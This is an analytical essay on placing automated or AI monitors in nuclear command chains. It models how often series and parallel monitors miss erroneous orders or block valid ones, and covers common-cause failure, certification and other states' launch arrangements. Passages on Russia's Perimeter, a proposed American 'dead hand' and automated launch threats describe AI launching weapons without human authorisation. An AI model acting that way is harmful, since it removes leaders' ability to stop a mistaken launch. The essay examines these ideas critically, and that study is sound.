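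The late monitors limit the size of the mistake. Usually only one or two crews launch, and the chance that all eight do is one in 100 million. The average is the same in both arrangements, at 0.8 crews per erroneous order, because all eight crews launch on the rare occasions when the early monitor misses an error. If the targeted country would respond to even one crew's missiles with its full arsenal, a small launch would be about as bad as a large one, and the early monitor would be nearly six times safer.

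For valid orders, the comparison reverses. There is an 8 per cent chance that at least one of the eight monitors wrongly blocks its crew, but the other crews can still launch. The chance that all eight block the same order is negligible, whereas the early monitor has a 1 per cent chance of blocking the whole force.

### Requiring two votes

Minuteman crews share their missiles, and a launch normally needs votes from two crews. If each of a squadron's five crews has a monitor, an erroneous order succeeds only when at least two of the monitors miss it. With each monitor independently missing 10 per cent of erroneous orders, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 8 per cent. If one vote were enough, the chance would be 41 per cent.

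| Arrangement, with independent monitors | Erroneous order causes a launch | Valid order causes no launch |
|---|---|---|
| One early monitor | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Eight crews, each able to launch alone | 57% | Practically never |
| Five crews, one vote needed | 41% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five crews, two votes needed | 8% | 1 in 20 million |
| Five crews, three votes needed | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

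The two-vote rule looks better than the early monitor on both measures, but the 8 per cent figure applies to one squadron. The 45 Minuteman launch centres form nine squadrons. If an erroneous order went to all of them, the chance that at least one squadron launched would be 53 per cent.

Requiring three votes would cut that to about 7 per cent. It would also make the squadron easier to disable, because an enemy would have to destroy only three of its five launch centres instead of four, unless an airborne command post supplied the missing vote.

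The model also assumes that the crews' monitors are as skilled as the one in the command centre. This overstates their skill, because crews know much less about why an order was sent. If their monitors missed half of all erroneous orders, the chance of a launch by one squadron under the two-vote rule would rise from 8 to 81 per cent.

### Monitors one after another

The military could instead put several monitors in series, so that an order must pass all of them. If each monitor lets through 10 per cent of erroneous orders and blocks 1 per cent of valid ones, three independent monitors together let through 0.1 per cent of erroneous orders (0.1³) and block about 3 per cent of valid ones (1 − 0.99³).

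Each extra monitor catches less than the one before it, at nearly the same price:

| Monitor added | Extra erroneous orders stopped, per 1,000 | Extra valid orders blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 10 |
| Second | 90 | 10 |
| Third | 9 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 10 |

If erroneous and valid orders were equally likely, and losing a valid order did as much harm as carrying out an erroneous one, the second monitor would be well worth adding and the third would do about as much harm as good. A fourth would make sense only if erroneous orders were about eleven times as likely or as harmful. Nobody knows the ratio, but anyone who proposes a fourth monitor is implicitly assuming a value for it.

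Three monitors side by side in the command centre could be set to block an order only when at least two of them object. They would then pass 2.8 per cent of erroneous orders and block 0.03 per cent of valid ones, both lower than for the single monitor. They would stop fewer erroneous orders than three monitors in series, but would block only about a hundredth as many valid ones.

Adding monitors at the crews to an early monitor helps only if the crews' monitors are good. With the original 10 per cent miss rate and the two-vote rule, an erroneous order would cause a launch somewhere in the Minuteman force about 5 per cent of the time. If the crews' monitors missed half of the errors, at least one of the nine squadrons would almost certainly launch whenever the early monitor failed. The overall rate would then be 10 per cent, the same as with the early monitor alone.

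### When the monitors share a fault

All these figures assume that the monitors err independently, but identical copies of one program can suffer common-cause failure. If the copies share every mistake, every arrangement performs the same as a single monitor, which lets 10 per cent of erroneous orders cause a launch and blocks 1 per cent of valid orders.

If the eight crews share the fault, the chance of any launch falls from 57 to 10 per cent. But if one crew launches, all eight do, so the late monitors no longer limit the size of the mistake.

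Even a small amount of sharing does most of the damage. Suppose that only one mistake in ten comes from a common fault:

| Arrangement | Result | Independent | One mistake in ten shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in series | Erroneous order passes | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Three in series | Valid order blocked | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Five crews, two votes | Erroneous order causes a launch | 8.1% | 7.8% | 10% |
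| Five crews, two votes | Valid order causes no launch | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The series loses most of its benefit but still blocks almost as many valid orders. The two-vote rule stops errors about as well as before, but a complete false block becomes 20,000 times more likely. Estimates for the rarest outcomes depend most on the assumption of independence, so a claim of "one in 20 million" deserves the most suspicion.

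Monitors can also miss the same errors even when they share no code. Suppose that 90 per cent of erroneous orders are garbled or practice messages, which every monitor on the order chain catches, and the other 10 per cent are based on false alarms, which none of them can detect. Each monitor then misses 10 per cent of the errors, and so do three in series. A monitor in the warning chain might catch some of the orders based on false alarms, but another on the order chain would not.

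The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to this kind of arithmetic altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly in that way. Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. In one test, a Navy pilot followed the plan and fired what should have been a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched to a better-placed missile, which was live.

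In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used Leveson's method to look for ways its interceptors could launch by accident. Leveson illustrates the findings with a fictional version of the system. In one scenario, the system sends a command that enables firing and then one that cancels it, but the two messages travel on different channels and arrive in the wrong order. A nuclear monitor could cause a similar problem. If an officer's release reached the transmitter before the monitor's hold, a valid order might stay blocked. A model that gives each part a failure rate would leave this out, because the officer and the monitor would both have done their jobs.

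### Perrow and Sagan on added safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a broader version of this worry after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity (the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot foresee) and tight coupling (trouble spreads faster than anyone can understand and stop it). Backups add complexity, so they can introduce new causes of the accidents they are supposed to prevent.

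During a missile warning, a nuclear command system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a slow conventional crisis it is still complex, but people have hours to notice that something is wrong. Perrow's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding a monitor that acts during an attack than to adding one that has ten minutes to send operators a question.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. A reply from MIT, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), accepts much of his criticism of redundancy but finds his conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. After the false alarm of 1979, NORAD used another remedy by moving its tests to a separate site, which removed a path for errors without adding a check to the live system.

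The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to the US nuclear arsenal. His book *Limits of Safety* draws on national security archives to describe how the arsenal's safety arrangements worked in practice. In *The American Scholar*, he writes that layers of safety devices and personnel checks can create a "problem of redundancy problem". *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applied the idea to whether nuclear sites should hire more guards after the attacks of September 2001.

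Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could mean less security. A common-mode error, such as an added guard who is a traitor, can defeat several protections at once. Guards may also shirk because they expect someone else to act, which he called social shirking. And managers may overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel protected.

In the model, a monitor becomes harmful if it leads staff to shirk enough. Suppose that the monitor misses one erroneous order in ten and that command-centre staff miss 2 per cent on their own. If the staff stay equally careful after the monitor arrives, only 0.2 per cent of erroneous orders get past both. If they relax and miss 25 per cent, 2.5 per cent get past both, which is worse than having no monitor. This monitor does harm whenever the staff's miss rate rises more than tenfold. That cannot happen if they already miss more than 10 per cent, so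 complacency is most dangerous where staff were very careful to begin with.

The same tenfold threshold applies to overcompensation. If commanders ran riskier exercises on the live system because they expected the monitor to catch any stray message, and mistaken orders became more than ten times as common, the monitor would make a launch more likely.

These effects need not occur. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors made the system backfire and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments are reasons to think carefully about the number of guards, not evidence that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of monitors. The military could measure shirking by inserting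 known errors in exercises and comparing how many the staff catch with and without a monitor.

### Can anyone know these rates?

If a monitor passes n independent trials without an error, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a monitor with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials, and that chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n.

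The rates in the model are fairly easy to test. About 30 trials with erroneous orders and no misses would show a miss rate below 10 per cent, and about 300 trials with valid orders and no false blocks would show a false-block rate below 1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 82 years of testing at one full exercise a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

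Testing the monitors separately is not a safe substitute for testing them together, because their failures may not be independent. If they are independent, thirty clean trials of each of three monitors might suggest that the series passes less than 0.1 per cent of errors. To show that rate directly, testers would need about 3,000 clean trials of all three together.

Computers could run tens of thousands of simulated orders in a day, but the formula applies only if the trials represent real conditions. Suppose a tenth of real launch orders would travel over a badly damaged network, and the monitor would block all of them. If the simulation includes no such orders, the monitor could pass 30,000 trials and still stop one valid order in ten during a war. No one has a record of real orders sent under nuclear attack to compare with the simulation.

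In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) nevertheless want governments to set a numerical limit on the risk, as regulators do for nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one in a million per reactor per year for large releases of radioactive material. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one in ten million per year for accidental nuclear launches.

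One proposal is to estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one error and branches at each safeguard. In its example, an AI reports a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the report, or operators may check the original sensor data. If neither happens, the false report becomes the basis for a recommended strike. Analysts multiply the probabilities along that branch, do the same for every other initial error, and add up the results.

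Such a limit would be extremely hard to meet. Bruce Blair described two mistaken launch orders, which is one every forty years over the roughly eighty years that nuclear weapons have existed. At that rate, the safeguards that follow a mistaken order would together have to stop all but one in 250,000 such orders. Demonstrating that directly would take about 750,000 trials without a failure.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that governments may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think even that finding would be useful, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Leveson's objection is a good reason not to trust the final number, but an event tree can still show which assumption matters most, which in the model is independence.

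### What nuclear certification requires

The US Air Force would have to certify a new monitor before using it with nuclear weapons. Certification covers software, procedures, equipment, facilities, personnel and organisations, according to an instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2024).

The software rules in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) apply to any weapon-system software that processes data to launch, arm, authorise or "monitor the use of" a nuclear weapon. They would clearly cover a monitor with a missile crew or on a weapon. It is less clear whether they would cover a program in a warning centre, although its mistakes could affect the president's decision.

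Software that validates a critical signal, such as the one that starts a missile's motors, needs the strictest kind of review. The reviewers must work for a different organisation from the developers, with separate management and funding. They check that the program does what it should and cannot do anything that would endanger the weapon, and they look for deliberate sabotage. They keep their tests secret from the developers. The developers may not hire former reviewers for the same project for at least three years. Finally, the reviewers compare the delivered program with the one they examined, bit for bit.

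Machine learning fits these rules badly. Reviewers must be able to understand and audit the source code easily, but a neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that are hard to interpret. The rules count data files and external parameters as software when they affect how a weapon system operates, so the learned numbers would probably need review too. A developer may use commercial software only if its source code is available for full review, which would be a serious obstacle to using a closed commercial model.

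A model that kept learning in service would also break the rule that units may use only the certified configuration. Developers could avoid this by freezing the model after training. A frozen model can give the same output every time for the same input, but reviewers would have to examine it again after each retraining, and 30,000 clean trials of the old version would no longer count directly as evidence for the new one.

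Fixed rules are much easier to certify than learned models, and a monitor in the command centre can use them for most of its work. Leveson would go further and exclude AI from nuclear command entirely, because engineers cannot adequately assure its behaviour. That exclusion seems too broad for a program that looks for failing parts in a copy of the maintenance data, but the lack of assurance is a strong argument against letting a learned model block orders.

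Safety certification would be a poor test for false blocks. The Air Force rules treat a launch signal that fails to get through as a reliability problem and generally not a safety concern. When software detects a serious fault that it cannot correct, it must return to a safe state and stop launch signals. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents in peacetime, but a monitor built this way could stop valid orders when battle damage caused the fault. The military would have to test for false blocks separately, under wartime conditions, before it could claim that a certified monitor met both the "always" and the "never" requirements.

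The rules may change. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists met for three days in 2025 to rewrite them, partly to keep up with emerging technology. The Air Force wanted to give developers more flexibility, but Segura mentions no new criteria for machine learning.

### Fail-safe reviews

Certification covers a particular program or piece of equipment, so several monitors could each be certified without anyone noticing that they all depended on the same data. A nuclear fail-safe review is a broader, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use.

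Congress ordered such a review in the defence authorisation act for 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Any nuclear-armed state can conduct its own review without negotiating with its rivals. The Initiative has held workshops on the subject with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

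The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out the AI reviews it called for in September 2026. Earlier reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The organisation warns that all three assumptions may no longer hold. It also points out that builders of the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

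Reviewers could start by mapping every component, data source and supplier that two or more monitors share. They could then make one shared component fail during an exercise and count how many monitors fail with it. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says tests should include human operators in realistic situations, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Results from rested staff who expect a test would probably understate shirking and automation bias.

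### How the published risk rankings compare

Several specialists have ranked uses of AI in nuclear systems by risk, without calculating error rates. Hays sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Strikes without human authorisation; launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models; advice that leaders treat as authoritative in a fast crisis |
| Medium | Message routing that leaves out decision-makers; targeting that misreads intentions; sorting information for command centres |
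| Low | Equipment diagnostics; maintenance scheduling; flagging anomalies; training simulators |

In their 2021 ranking for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller agree with Hays about the most dangerous uses. They rate automated retaliation as highly risky and recommend a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems. But they consider both decision support and more reliable communications relatively low in risk, while Hays puts some forms of decision support in the high tier and some forms of routing in the medium tier.

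Part of the disagreement arises because the categories are broad. "Decision support" can mean a planning tool that staff check over several weeks or advice to a president with six minutes left. Hays's high rating applies only to the second kind. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes a similar distinction and also favours AI for predictive maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' memo rates using AI for early warning and decision support as riskier than using it to model how warheads age.

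Hays also recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. The model supports this for communications, where extra routes help a valid order arrive. The advice needs qualifying for monitors, because adding checks in series blocks more valid orders, and adding crews who can launch alone gives an erroneous order more chances to succeed.

None of these rankings accounts for how many copies of a program the military installs or what each copy can block. Hays puts anomaly flagging in the low tier, which is reasonable for a program that shows an officer a warning but not for identical copies that can block orders in every command centre.

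## How other states' command structures change the answer

The American answer depends on a president who can order a launch alone and may have only minutes to do so before missiles land. Other nuclear-armed states divide this authority differently, and some do not plan to launch so quickly. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all see value in AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions. How each state integrates it depends on its doctrine, military culture and civil-military relations. Apart from the United States, nuclear-armed states publish very little on the subject, so the table gives the usual outside account of each.

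| State | Who can order nuclear use | Does it plan to launch before missiles land? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | It keeps the option |
| Russia | Probably the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Soviet plans relied on waiting; doctrine since 2020 allows it |
| Britain | The prime minister, or the prime minister's letter after a devastating attack | No |
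| China | Top party leaders, through the Central Military Commission | Not traditionally, but it may be adding the option |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister | No |
| Pakistan | A civilian and military authority chaired by the prime minister | Flight times leave almost no chance to |

### Russia's two-stage order

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs and interviews, because almost no documents are available:

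1. The early-warning system reports an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target or a massive launch. Officers may have to confirm it before it reaches the General Staff, although the gravest alarms may go up automatically.
2. The General Staff's duty officer connects the leaders on a secure network.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from their "nuclear suitcases". In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
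4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. They might have let a single explosion pass as an accident.

A false alarm could pass the first three steps without causing a launch, because nothing would explode. The Soviet Union could wait because it needed few surviving launchers to retaliate. By one document's estimate, only 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

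Under this procedure, a monitor matters somewhat less at the warning centre, where it would mostly prevent unnecessary preliminary commands, and more at the General Staff, where it could check the reports of explosions before the leaders act on them.

Russia may no longer wait for explosions before it retaliates. Since 2020 its doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. If Russia now intends to fire on warning, its warning centre would matter as much as NORAD does. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed and that the new wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether it has changed.

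### Perimeter

A country that waits for explosions risks losing its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a set of command rockets that could broadcast launch orders in flight, much like the American Emergency Rocket Communications System. Around 1984 it became part of a larger arrangement, often called the Dead Hand. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it works in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give a similar account:

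1. In a crisis, someone in the military leadership switches the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks for a working link to the leadership. If the link works, nothing further happens.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a protected bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts their number at three. They would fire the command rockets, which would launch the remaining missiles.

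In Podvig's account, a reserve command post can act only if the leaders have authorised it through a preliminary command and the General Staff's central command post has been lost.

Specialists disagree about whether the last step needs a human. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union had automated retaliation. RAND also describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig argues in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) that Perimeter is only a communication system and that nobody built the automatic version. He cites a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention.

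Former Soviet officials gave conflicting testimony about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger for its command rockets. In Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, the engineer Viktor Surikov says that he and his staff designed a trigger that would have fired the rockets automatically. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Another general said the military had found such systems too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several others in the same interviews said the trigger was deployed, for use only in crises.

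Surikov had little reason to deny that his own design was used, and Belyakov's complaint fits his account. Both accounts make it more likely that officers in the bunker would decide. How much freedom those officers would have is unknown.

Perimeter puts automation at the point where human control has already failed. Thompson argues that this made the world safer. Soviet leaders believed they might have ten minutes to respond to a warning, and if they trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was real.

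The drawback is that losing contact with the capital counts as one of the conditions for a launch. If the leaders sent a preliminary command because of a false alarm, and a nuclear accident near Moscow then cut their communications, the conditions might all be met without an attack. RAND treats a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

After communications fail in the Russian system, a monitor could therefore do the most good at the reserve command post. It could check for other explanations of the silence and count the explosions, since a real attempt to destroy the leadership would probably involve many. Launch crews are a poor place for a monitor because the command rockets send orders directly to the silos, so it could not rely on the crews to hold a launch.

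### Threats that a computer would carry out

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a state could also automate launches to coerce an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation could make the threat more believable, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to account for them.

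Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on three groups in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real.

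| Group | Believed Russia more likely to use nuclear weapons if the threat was automated? | Less willing to defy the threat if it was automated? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |

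In the 2023 group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. The February 2024 survey omitted a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. Members of Parliament saw both versions and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for each. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, or found it easier to justify backing down.

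In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that Russia could use automation to shield an invasion of Estonia or Poland. They report that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the 2023 group showed both effects. Respondents were also told that the automated system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to verify.

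Threatening to launch automatically is seriously dangerous because the threat works by removing the checks between a warning and a launch. A false alarm from one radar could fire a weapon. A monitor that could delay the launch would make the system safer but the threat less frightening, so a government that wanted to intimidate its neighbours would have a reason to leave the monitor out.

### The proposed American dead hand

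Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed an American system for a different reason. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They believed an AI system with responses decided in advance could do all three in time.

Despite its name, this system would be riskier than Perimeter. Perimeter acts only after a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership, while the American system would choose a response based on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would automate the judgement that is hardest to check, while the president might still be alive and able to make it.

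Horowitz objected, in comments to Field, that developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks and that people might trust it too much. In one study Field describes, pilots had said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had not existed. Horowitz also doubted that the United States needed to respond so quickly, since its surviving forces could always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike would come only after a first strike had landed.

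War on the Rocks, which had published the proposal, ran a reply calling it "a recipe for disaster". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, admitted that the response had been mostly critical and said the proposal's title was meant to attract readers. But Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, arguing that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president decide in time.

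Forces and command posts that can survive an attack would ease that problem without making a false alarm more dangerous.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain plans for the loss of its leaders without automation. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, and one is kept in a safe on each of the country's missile submarines. A commander who has lost contact with Britain, and concludes that an attack has destroyed its government, opens the letter and follows it. The possible orders reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

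The hardest question for a British submarine commander who loses contact with home is whether the country has been destroyed. By a well-known account, one test was whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting. An automated monitor could help by listening to many military and civilian signals and recording when each one stopped.

Suppose a submarine's monitor listens to four British radio stations, and each has a one in 100 chance of being off the air on a given day because of an ordinary fault. If the faults are independent, all four will be silent on only one day in 100 million. But if the submarine's own receiver fails one day in 1,000, a failed receiver is by far the most likely explanation for the silence. The monitor should therefore check for foreign stations too, since hearing one from Brazil, for example, would show that the receiver is working.

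Britain's command structure strengthens the case for putting a monitor that informs or warns on the submarine, because the crew can wait for days while the monitor gathers evidence. But the monitor could not establish for the commander who had attacked Britain, or whether the prime minister would have written the same letter after learning what had happened.

A monitor that can block a launch is more appealing in Britain than in the United States, because British crews can launch without a code from outside. It is also more dangerous, because Britain may have only one missile submarine at sea, and a false block on that boat could disable the whole deterrent. The warning centre matters less, because Britain does not have to launch before missiles land. The tests for opening the prime minister's letter of last resort are secret, so outsiders cannot say how much a monitor would add to them.

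### China's shorter route to a launch

For decades China had a small nuclear force, promised not to use nuclear weapons first and was believed to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The early Soviet force was similar. Podvig describes a separate organisation that held the warheads, whose staff had to take them out of storage, move them and attach them to missiles before anyone could launch. This gives people hours to notice a mistaken order. A monitor at the storage site could compare each request for a warhead with the leadership's decision, and a ten-minute delay would hardly matter.

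China is now building a larger force that can respond faster. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an estimate that the force will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. The US Department of Defense believes China has loaded missiles into some of its new silos and is working towards launching on warning, with new satellites and radars to detect an attack.

If that is right, a monitor would be much less useful at the storage site and more useful at the warning centre. China's warning network is also newer than the American one, so its officers have had fewer years to discover its faults. The Americans caught their false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because several command posts could look at the sensor data directly. A simpler system with one main centre would have fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed, but also fewer people able to contradict a false alarm.

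Nobody outside China can say how many command posts receive the raw data, how many silo missiles carry warheads in peacetime, or whether Xi Jinping could order a launch alone. If the warheads are still in storage, an American-style monitor in the warning centre would address a problem that China does not yet have.

### Collective decisions in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both give the decision to use nuclear weapons to a group. India's Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, authorises their use, and a separate council led by the national security adviser carries out its decisions. Pakistan's National Command Authority brings ministers and military chiefs together, and its military-run secretariat manages the weapons. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, with some exceptions, while Pakistan makes no such promise because it wants to deter India's larger conventional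 army.

A group is a useful check only if its members judge for themselves. Suppose each of three leaders has a one in ten chance of believing a particular false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance that all three believe it is one in 1,000. If they all rely on one AI summary, and so are all right or wrong together, the chance is one in ten. The same would apply to the Russian leaders' conference. An AI adviser in either country should therefore work for at most one member, or the members should receive separate assessments from different sources.

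In South Asia, a monitor in the warning centre would be of limited use. A ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in five to ten minutes, while detecting an attack, judging it and launching would take about nine minutes even with American equipment. Neither state can therefore sensibly plan to retaliate before the missiles land, though a monitor could still stop a false alarm from causing panic.

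Monitoring at storage sites and launch units becomes more important. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan about seven minutes later. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. A monitor at the launcher might have prevented the launch, but one in the warning chain or beside the prime minister could not have.

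Central control would be hardest to keep in a war. Pakistan has short-range nuclear missiles for use against an invading army, and might have to move them near the front, where jamming or bombing could cut their links to the leadership. A monitor that blocked every unconfirmed launch would prevent an isolated officer from starting a nuclear war, but India could then hope to disable the missiles by jamming those links. Neither government has published enough about its locks and codes to show whether such a monitor would add anything. It is also unclear what India's missile submarines, which have to carry their warheads at sea, need from shore before they can fire.

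### When two monitors react to each other

A country may move its warheads out of storage only to protect them from attack, but to its rival this looks the same as getting ready to fire. Burr and Savranskaya describe a Cold War case in which Soviet officers saw from satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected, and concluded that the missiles were meant for a first strike. Both sides kept plans to attack if they saw the other preparing to.

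VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike, made this kind of suspicion worse. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already feared, and its bias contributed to the Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983 (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

Two such programs could raise each other's alert levels. Suppose a false alarm raises country A's alert by an amount s. Country B then raises its own alert by a fraction k of the rise it sees in A, and A reacts to B in the same way. A's total rise is a = s + kb, and B's is b = ka, so a = s/(1 − k²). If each side matches half of what it sees, A's alert rises a third more than the false alarm alone would cause. If each matches nine-tenths, it rises more than five times as much. If each matches all of it, the alerts rise without limit in this model.

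When two states' automated systems react to each other, human leaders can break the loop by asking what the other side is reacting to, but they need time to do it. The "flash crash" of 2010 shows how quickly such a loop can do damage. Automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a country might not recover from a nuclear exchange.

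One remedy is to give each warning centre a record of its own side's movements. If state A's bomber crews start their engines and state B's crews do the same five minutes later, A's monitor should treat that mainly as a reaction and not as new evidence of an attack. This would require changes to secrecy rules as well as software, because the people who watch the enemy do not always know what their own forces are doing.

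Governments could also tell each other what their precautions mean. Belyakov's 1985 document suggested notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. But an American president receiving that message in a crisis might have taken it as a sign that Moscow was about to strike. The Soviet Union kept even Perimeter secret, in Thompson's view partly because an enemy who knew about it could try to disable or trick it. A state that explains its monitor to a rival faces the same risk, so it may be safer to explain what the monitor is allowed to do than how it works.
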